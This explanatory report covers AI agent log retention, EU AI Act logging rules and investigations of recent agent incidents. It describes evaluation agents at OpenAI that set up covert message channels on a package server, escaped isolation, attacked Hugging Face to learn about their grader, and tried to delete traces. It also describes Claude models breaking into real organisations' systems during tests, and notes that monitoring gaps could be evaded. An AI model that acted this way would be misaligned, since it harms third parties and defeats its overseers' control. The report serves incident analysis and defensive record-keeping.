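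OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this. The exercise covered the system as it stood through July 21, so its results don't show how well the expanded monitoring works. The full findings went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff in a 61-page report. Publishing every detail could help someone evade the monitors, but publishing a coverage figure for each type of agent would reveal much less and let outsiders see whether the gaps are closing.

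| METR's assessment | What METR could see | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and selected non-public information; one researcher worked inside Anthropic | Non-public information from the companies |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Code, monitor prompts and settings, documents, staff interviews | The 61-page report |
| Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Examples missing from the public Risk Report |
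| Anthropic's research automation assessment, November 2026 | The internal Risk Report and extensive other non-public data | Some redacted information, with the important redactions described |

The last of these, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered how much AI was speeding up AI research, so it did not update METR's verdict on monitoring. Its terms were better, though. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

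Other outsiders have less access. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar listed questions that the company had not fully answered. These questions included which models, dates and types of evaluation the company's search of about 141,000 runs had covered, and what the models' reasoning traces showed.

Anthropic has since proposed regular public measures of AI development, including how well people oversee the actions of its agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. They could compare the list of agents running inside the company with the list of agents its monitors cover, which outsiders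 cannot do from published transcripts or detection rates.

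## How long records are kept, and what law and privacy require

An outside evaluator with full access to a company's systems can read only the records that still exist. Some failures take months to surface, and by then the model provider has usually deleted its copy of the run.

### What the model providers keep

Companies usually reach a hosted model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its *API and data retention* states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, so a customer shouldn't count on Anthropic keeping records for even a month. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. A Microsoft employee also gave a 30-day limit for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure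 cloud, in a forum answer titled *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025).

Some customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses after answering a request. Both companies approve these contracts case by case. Anthropic says it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but those results could show only that a request looked dangerous, not what the agent had read. The contracts don't cover some features. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and keeps the transcripts of agents that run on its managed service until the customer deletes them.

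Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, now including Claude Fable 5.2, even for most customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Under the newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrangement, eligible customers can keep the safety data in their own storage instead.

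In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI instead committed to keeping its zero data retention contracts and previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests. The content stays with the customer, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert, but not the text that triggered it.

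| Service | How long the provider keeps the content | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law |
| Anthropic API, zero retention | Not after the response | Flagged content, legal holds, features outside the contract |
| Anthropic's most capable models | 30 days | Longer if flagged; customer storage under the newer arrangement |
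| Anthropic's managed agents | Until the customer deletes them | Customers who host the agents themselves store the transcripts |
| Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's Compliance API | 6 years by default | The customer's own limit; sessions under zero retention |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | 30 days in its logs | Longer if the law requires it |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not after processing | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
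| OpenAI models on Azure (February 2025) | Up to 30 days | None stored under approved modified monitoring |

The exceptions for flagged content help providers find misuse, but they would rarely preserve evidence of an honest mistake. For example, a misuse classifier would not flag an agent for forgetting a rule about unpaid invoices.

### An incident in January, discovered in August

Suppose the retailer's agent had read the blank dates correctly but still lost the invoice rule during compaction. It would have deleted only inactive customers, including some who owed money. Nobody would notice the next morning, but seven months later an accountant would find debts with no matching customer record.

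| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The agent deletes the customers; under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no copy |
| 11 February | The provider's standard 30-day period ends |
| 12 April | The retailer's database backup expires, if it keeps backups for 90 days |
| 12 July | Logs that the retailer keeps for six months expire |
| 12 August | The accountant finds the debts |

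By August, the retailer could not restore the deleted customer records or find out why the agent had deleted them. A legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records relevant to a dispute, would come too late because it preserves only what still exists. If the engineer had used Claude Code and the company had kept the default six-year retention period, the transcript would probably still exist, but only because of a setting that nobody chose with this failure in mind.

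Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a vendor's blog post, distinguishes the provider's retention period from the customer's own. The customer controls only its own, so the provider's copy is a poor backup even where 30 days would be long enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to keep logs, but the requirement doesn't apply yet. High-risk systems include safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I) and systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification (Annex III). The requirement probably wouldn't cover the retailer's clean-up agent, but it would normally cover an agent that ranked the retailer's job applicants.

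In the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. A software firm that builds a hiring agent on Claude would be the provider of that agent, although Anthropic supplies the model. The European Commission's *Article 12* contains the Act's text on logging, and a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the articles on keeping the logs.

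| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12(1) | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | What counts as an event |
| 12(2) | The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale and to monitoring by deployers | Which events those are |
| 12(3) | Remote biometric identification systems must record times of use, the reference database, matching inputs and the people who verified results | There is no such list for other systems |
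| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months | When six months is too short; whose control a log is under |
| 26(6) | Deployers have the same duty for the logs under their control | The same |

Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls, reasoning, permissions or environment state, so a hiring agent could comply with either full transcripts or a much less detailed list of events. The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have none left to read in the August case.

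AESIA's non-binding guide suggests fields for a log, including the model version, inputs, outputs and user authorisation details, but lets each organisation decide what it needs. It suggests listing known risks, then deciding for each measure against a risk whether to record an event. Like the tail-sampling rules described earlier, this method covers only failures that somebody foresaw.

The words "under their control" are also hard to apply to agents, because different firms may hold different parts of the record. The firm that sells the hiring agent may run the harness, the employer may hold the applicant database, and the model supplier may hold the only readable reasoning. If the model supplier is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring agent, Articles 19 and 26 don't clearly oblige anyone to keep that reasoning. Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the agent's provider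 and the model supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A careful provider could use that agreement to secure the reasoning after a serious incident.

### When the duties start

The logging rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems under Annex I, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems follows the same two dates, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

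Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a firm that launched a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without the required logs. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

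It is harder to say when an agent's design has changed than when a machine's has. A vendor might replace the model or add a tool, and an agent with a stored memory can behave differently even if the vendor changes nothing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That inventory would also be a sensible first draft of a telemetry plan, because it covers what the agent can reach without requiring anyone to predict a particular failure.

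Official guidance may eventually fill some of the gaps, but the European Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). Guidance on the obligations was to follow.

### The logging standard and the state laws

Companies may get more detail from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. In September, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but describes the German version as a draft. A company should confirm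 that the standard is final before writing it into a contract.

The standard sets out common logging capabilities, requirements and an information model, and is meant for companies to use with a risk management system. Following it would not by itself create a legal presumption that a company meets Article 12. That presumption is meant to come from a European standard, EN 18229-1, which was still at an earlier stage in June. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and tells companies to identify the appropriate events through risk management. Both standards therefore seem likely to depend, as the Act does, on companies foreseeing which events they will need to record.

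Two US states require AI developers to file incident reports, which are hard to write without records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. Neither law sets a retention period for agents' transcripts. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a developer may have deleted the transcripts months earlier and could report an incident on time with very little to put in the report.

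### The case for keeping less

Almost all stored transcripts describe runs that nobody will ever need to investigate, but they may still contain details of a customer's medical problem, an employee's unfinished work or a company's plans. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Possible future use is a weak purpose for keeping a conversation about someone's debts. Transcripts also often contain data about people who didn't choose to use the agent, such as the retailer's customers, who never agreed to have their records copied into a tool result.

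Long retention also increases what an intruder can steal. A company with 10,000 runs a day holds 300,000 transcripts if it deletes them after 30 days and about 22 million if it keeps them for six years. One break-in exposes them all, and some may contain old passwords that still work. Customers who ask for zero retention often have their own duties to protect financial or health records. Deletion gives those records protection that no access policy can, because nobody can steal or misuse a deleted file.

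An agent's transcript can amount to a record of how employees work, including the questions they asked, the mistakes they made and the time they took. Shi and DiFranzo cite research which found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. A manager who gains access to transcripts after a database failure could later use them in a performance review. Airline pilots made a similar objection to 25-hour recorders. Workers who distrust the log may also move sensitive tasks to a personal account, where the company records nothing.

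Stored records can also become evidence in lawsuits. In 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users with no part in the dispute had chosen to delete. A company that deletes records on a fixed, reasonable schedule has fewer to search and hand over, though it must stop deleting relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit.

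Many records also go unread. After the summer's incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned companies that "logs no one queries are archaeology". A team that reviews its agents' work within a week may learn more from 30 days of transcripts than a team that neglects this review would from six years of them.

This is a strong case against keeping everything for years, but it doesn't justify a uniform 30-day limit. Quick review works for failures that a reviewer can recognise at the time, but the January deletion would have looked like a routine clean-up. Anthropic's search in July 2026 covered activity from April, which would have been impossible if it had deleted those transcripts after a month.

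### Testing the compromises

Keeping full transcripts briefly and a small record of actions and permissions for longer, as recommended earlier, would only partly help here. In August, the small record would show the retailer which script deleted the customers and who had authorised it. But it wouldn't contain the lost invoice rule, so the retailer could assign responsibility but wouldn't know what to repair.

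How much a short retention period loses depends on how quickly people notice failures. If people discover half of the remaining unnoticed failures every *m* days, the share still undiscovered when a retention period of *T* days ends is 2^(−T/m).

| Retention period | Share lost if half surface every 30 days | Share lost if half surface every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 79% |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 50% |
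| 180 days | 1.6% | 25% |
| 365 days | Under 0.1% | 6% |

Real delays won't follow this curve exactly, and failures that surface only at an annual check will do worse than it predicts. But the table shows why one retention period is unlikely to suit every agent. People tend to complain about a broken website within hours, while a wrong entry in the accounts may go unnoticed until the audit. The retailer could keep complete transcripts for 13 months, long enough to include one annual audit, but only for runs with permission to delete customer records. If 200 of its 10,000 daily runs had that permission, it would hold about 79,000 transcripts instead of nearly 4 million. Each transcript must include the sub-agents' work and the text from before compaction, and the database backups for those runs must be kept for the same period.

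Anthropic's rules for access to its 30-day store are a reasonable model. By default none of its staff can read the conversations, a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Darinor recommends a similar separation for the agent, whose harness should write to an append-only log that the agent cannot read. These controls work well against curious managers and agents that might alter their own history, but they don't stop a court order, and a company can relax them later. Customer-held keys, as in OpenAI's design, give stronger protection, but they also let the customer refuse to show the text to an investigator, which is acceptable when the customer is the victim but a serious weakness when the customer's agent has harmed someone else.

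Software can redact sensitive text before storing a record. Removing live passwords takes away almost nothing an investigator needs. For other data, somebody has to decide in advance which details will never matter, which is as hard as deciding what to record in the first place. In the first version of the retailer's failure, a filter that masked the whole "last_login" column as personal data would have hidden that some dates were blank. Replacing each customer's name with a consistent code and leaving empty fields visibly empty would have protected most of the customers' privacy and kept the clue. A team can test its filter by running it over transcripts of past failures and asking someone unfamiliar with them to find the causes. If the filter hides a cause, it is safer to store the original under restricted access and redact the copies that people read.

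## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: which records existed and which were missing

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but from July 8, agents left each other messages on an internal server and found ways onto the internet to try to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents used this message board. Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials, private data and source code. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

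No single record covers the whole incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts, but the most detailed study of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

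| Record | What it showed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | Actions, results and full reasoning | Times of individual actions; parts lost when containers reset |
| Package server's cache | Messages between agents, with times | Reliable authorship; messages sent elsewhere |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Unusual activity on its own systems | The agents' purpose; the attack on Hugging Face |
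| Hugging Face's logs | Actions on its systems and the credentials involved | Who was running the agents, and why |
| Logs and files on outside services | Early steps of the attack; stored credentials | Any assurance that they were complete |

### Transcripts with reasoning but no times

Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI selected most of them with a text search, and AI models did most of the reading.

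The agents' reasoning explains why they broke into Hugging Face when they already had the answers that ExploitGym required. They had worked these out within hours of opening the message board and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They kept looking for information about the grader and hoped to find some at Hugging Face. To an investigator with only the agents' commands, the break-in would have looked like an attempt to get answers they already had.

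Even with the agents' reasoning available, the published accounts differ on the main motive. OpenAI says the agents attacked to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn about the grader. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. It labelled the grader as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The motives also overlap, so the transcripts give both accounts some support.

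Resampling might have helped, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known how the grader worked.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. It did retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, so the information existed for at least those calls but was hard to recover. A harness can avoid this problem by recording a timestamp with each entry, which takes only a few extra bytes. In an incident with 1,200 agents, investigators need these times to order events across transcripts and work out which agent learned from which.

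Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as when it checked its computer's date or received a dated reply from a website. They spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If entry 100 happened at 10:00 and entry 160 at 10:30, they would place entry 120 at 10:10. The estimates are inaccurate when one step takes much longer than the others. If the command at entry 110 ran for 25 of those 30 minutes, entry 120 would have happened at about 10:27.

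To check the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden ones had close neighbours.

The 20 exact times from OpenAI provided a second check. Ten were for moments when the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures were right to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but this check included moments when the agent had not seen a clock.

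The estimates also fit the dated events in OpenAI's technical report. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 9:40 on July 10, and OpenAI puts it at 9:41. They put the first command that agents ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on July 11, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. The agreement is not fully independent, since Wijk and colleagues used OpenAI's timeline for some technical details. They also report that the agent found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14. The reconstructed times are accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but not to tell which of two agents acted first if they acted a minute apart.

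Other parts of the transcripts are missing. When a container reset, the recent part of the agent's transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of it. Some transcripts also seem to stop before the run did. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know. A field in which the harness recorded why each run ended could have shown the cause. Agents also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as tests.

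### The package server as an unplanned record

The agents exchanged most of their messages through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages without using the internet directly. The server kept copies of files in a cache for reuse. Agents discovered they could create folders in this cache, and they wrote messages in the folder names. The server recorded each folder name with a timestamp. OpenAI had not planned to record conversations between these agents because it did not intend them to communicate with each other.

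OpenAI copied the cache on July 20. The copy contained about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names that began with the two letters that agents used to mark messages, and most of these were fragments of larger files that the agents had split up. After reassembling them, Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They decoded roughly three quarters of the files but examined far fewer.

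The cache preserved some of what the transcripts had lost. One agent found messages it had written but didn't remember sending, because a reset had erased that part of its run. Timestamps in the cache also helped the investigators date the early parts of some transcripts.

However, it didn't reliably show who had written each message, because agents chose their own names and could post under any name. One agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another. The investigators needed the transcripts to establish who had written what, and the messages were hard to understand without them. At first they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The name usually referred to an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

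OpenAI had already lost or set aside an earlier record of this kind. Agents had been leaving messages on the server since May, and OpenAI replaced it on July 6 after finding that the agents had taken it over. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the replacement erased all the messages on the earlier board. But OpenAI's report says responders preserved the old server's storage, and quotes a message from May 12. OpenAI must therefore have kept some evidence of the earlier exchanges, either in that storage or in transcripts. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

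Agents could also have changed the later messages before anyone copied them. They gained administrator access to the new server on July 13 and again on July 19, a day before OpenAI made its copy. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no successful attempts. They think a significant change is unlikely but couldn't rule it out. An append-only copy on a machine the agents couldn't reach would have shown whether any messages were changed.

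Some conversations also took place outside the main board. Agents had begun using another part of the server about five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through an outside service or Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the server. Wijk and colleagues consider this consistent with what they saw, but did not investigate it carefully. The estimate does not cover messages sent by other routes, though their scans suggest these were a small minority.

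### Measuring the gap with a second record

Because the cache and the transcripts recorded the same activity separately, the investigators could use the cache to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 messages posted between July 7 and July 13, leaving out file fragments. An AI model then searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message.

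It found the action for 93 of the messages. For six more, it identified a likely author but not the action, mostly because the message came after the saved transcript ended or from a stretch that a reset had erased. One message had no identifiable author.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, but contained only a bit over 90% of that activity. The latter figure comes from 93 successes in a sample of 100, so the true share could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate put the activity lost to resets at 3% to 4%, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI redacted parts of the method. Both estimates describe agents that used the board, so an agent that worked alone and posted nothing could not appear in the sample, however much of its transcript was missing.

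The same test had already revealed a much larger gap during the investigators' second visit, in early August. They had about 285 transcripts at the time and could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages, estimated the transcripts' coverage at roughly 30%, and then supplied the larger set of transcripts. Without the cache, the investigators would have had much less evidence that most of the attack was missing from their transcripts.

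Any company whose agents write to a system with its own log can run this test. The retailer could pick 100 deletions at random from its database log and look for the run that made each one. The nightly job's deletions would have no matching action at the time they happened, so the overseer would learn that something was running after the agent had stopped.

### Early signals inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of the agents' behaviour well before the attack. According to OpenAI, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

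| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had | What happened to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of unauthorised internet access | It did not lead to a response that prevented the later events |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but let the test continue |
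| July 5 | An unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken over the package server | Responders fixed the server, but incident leaders did not recognise the significance of the messages |
| July 8–13 | Transcripts and messages describing the attack | Nobody at OpenAI identified the attack |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym within six hours |

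A team had seen the message board in May, but OpenAI does not explain what the team did next. The responders on call also found the board on June 27. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board and its importance. The main failure was therefore in passing the information on.

The June alert was also easy to misjudge because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. This may be why the responders saw no need to stop it, although OpenAI does not give their reasons. The day before the alert, agents had gained administrator access to the package server and created two accounts with administrator powers. Evidence of this was on the server, but responders reported finding an unauthorised account only on July 5, after the agents' traffic had made the server unavailable. Many agents shared a login, so the name on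 an ordinary access log would not have shown which of them was responsible.

On July 5, responders correctly recognised that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, blocked the weakness and reported it to the server's maker. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents created a new message board the next day. OpenAI later found that the main model had learned to use improvised channels during training, when the earlier board was available, and repairing the server did not change that behaviour. The incident file from July 5 needed to connect the damage with the model, the agents' messages and the earlier alert about the same test, because the server fault was only part of the problem.

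During the attack, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI recorded it. But OpenAI's monitoring then focused on internal coding agents, and nobody used these records in time.

The alert that eventually exposed the agents concerned activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, as agents were gaining control of more of that infrastructure, a security tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server. OpenAI says that nothing then indicated a connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI describes no interference with the tool's alerts, but credentials for a tool that monitors agents should be stored where the agents cannot find them.

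### What Hugging Face and outsiders could see

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. It uses an AI model to sort security signals, and a combination of those signals revealed the compromise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). The company then analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct the order of events and identify the credentials involved, but it could not tell which model had taken the actions. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It had no access to the agents' reasoning, which would have shown that they were trying to pass a test.

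The disclosure suggests that alerts were also slow to reach responders. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first alert or how long anyone took to see it, so an outsider can't tell how much of the attack a faster response would have prevented.

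Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its log. It first sent the log to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. A team that plans to investigate its logs with AI should first test its model on logs from an old incident, because otherwise it may not learn until an emergency that its requests will be blocked.

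The fuller reconstruction is in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27. An animated replay with nearly the same title, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), puts the number of logged actions at 17,613 and sorts them into about 6,280 groups. A summary of the report, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), gives daily figures that add up to the same total:

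| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Working from a third party's sandbox |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Gathering information |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The reconstruction begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9, more than two days before agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face describes the activity at that stage as contained to a third-party sandbox. Hugging Face's server logs could not have covered those actions, so this part of the reconstruction depends on logs the agents left in the sandbox. They account for much of the first day, which makes up about a fifth of the total.

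The sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code there, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (quoted in Willison, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face decided how long the sandbox would keep its logs. If the customer had deleted the sandbox after a day, as many people do with temporary machines, Hugging Face might have lost the records of how the incident began.

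The total also can't show how complete the reconstruction is, because it counts only the actions that Hugging Face recovered, and no one has published an equivalent of the 100-message test for it. Comparing the 17,613 actions with the roughly 70,000 messages and files on the board doesn't help either, since an agent might send ten messages about one command or run a hundred commands without sending any.

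Agents left further evidence on public websites. In September, outside researchers used it to write Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, and published the underlying data. They report behaviour previously unknown to the public, including that the agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched its internal Slack chat for information about their test. This evidence is valuable because neither company selected it. But the researchers also found that agents had tried to remove traces of their work, so actions missing from the public evidence may still have happened.

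### The credentials that joined two investigations

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible, and Hugging Face had a log of the agents' actions, but neither company knew that the two records covered the same events.

After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's investigation led to an account at an outside storage service, which its report calls Organization 1. Agents had used the account to store files and credentials. Responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the files OpenAI preserved from the account, and they contacted Hugging Face about them on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference,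 describes this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

Both companies had found traces of the same credentials, which OpenAI says made a shared incident possible. Credentials are often long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to record the same one by coincidence. The match did not prove a shared incident, because some of the Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected were already public, and an unrelated attacker could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported that the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had also appeared in its investigation. A coincidence was then very unlikely, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use both.

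The companies might have made the connection on July 17. Hugging Face may not have recognised the server's address as OpenAI's, or may not yet have found it, but OpenAI would have recognised it immediately on seeing it. When two organisations first discuss an incident, they can exchange lists of suspicious addresses, accounts and credentials with little effort, even if one of them seems to be only a worried customer.

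The link also depended on OpenAI having the credentials to compare. An ordinary hash would have been enough for the comparison, and Hugging Face could have used it to identify and revoke the credential without OpenAI sending the credential itself. An ordinary hash is safe for a long random credential, though not for a short password. The keyed hash suggested earlier as a substitute for live tokens in telemetry would not have worked, because two companies with different secret keys get different hashes from the same credential.

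## The Claude evaluation incidents: what full transcripts could settle

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to estimate when agents acted and work around erased stretches of transcript. Anthropic had fuller records of seven evaluation runs in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It could read the models' reasoning, tool calls and tool results in order. Even so, it gave an explanation in July 2026 that it withdrew in September, after it had begun to test the same transcripts as well as read them.

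### Four incidents in seven runs

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

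Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On September 9, it added a fourth, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software; 15 outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
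| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent lost access |
| Internal research model (one run) | Lost its target, then broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Accidentally cut off its target, then took administrator control of a third party's machine | The agent used up its token budget |

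By July 30, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The transcripts were the main evidence in these incidents, whereas Hugging Face had detected its attackers and reconstructed their actions from its own logs.

A transcript shows only what reached the agent, so some basic facts remained uncertain. Anthropic has only inferred that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Opus 4.7 found accounts in the real company's user list, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. The company's access logs would be better evidence of who did. Anthropic first reported that the internal research model had entered several neighbouring systems, but corrected this a day later because the model had tried several and entered only one.

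### How to notice an open connection

Anthropic names three precautions that could have exposed the problem sooner: checking every path to the internet before the evaluations, monitoring the evaluation logs live, and reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. In a sealed test, the network log is the easiest to interpret. Any traffic to a public address, apart from calls to the model itself, means something is wrong, whatever the agent writes about it. Mythos 5 first reached the internet around its 30th action and published its package around its 1,400th. An alert at the first outside connection would have left plenty of time to stop the run.

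A live check before the run could have prevented the incident. In such a check, someone tries to open an outside website from inside the environment and confirms that the attempt fails. The check has to cover every machine the agent might control. Opus 4.7's own container had direct internet access, but the internal research model got out through the machines it was attacking, and Mythos 5 used credentials it found during the exercise. A check from the agent's own machine could have missed both of the latter routes. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model attempt an escape under close supervision.

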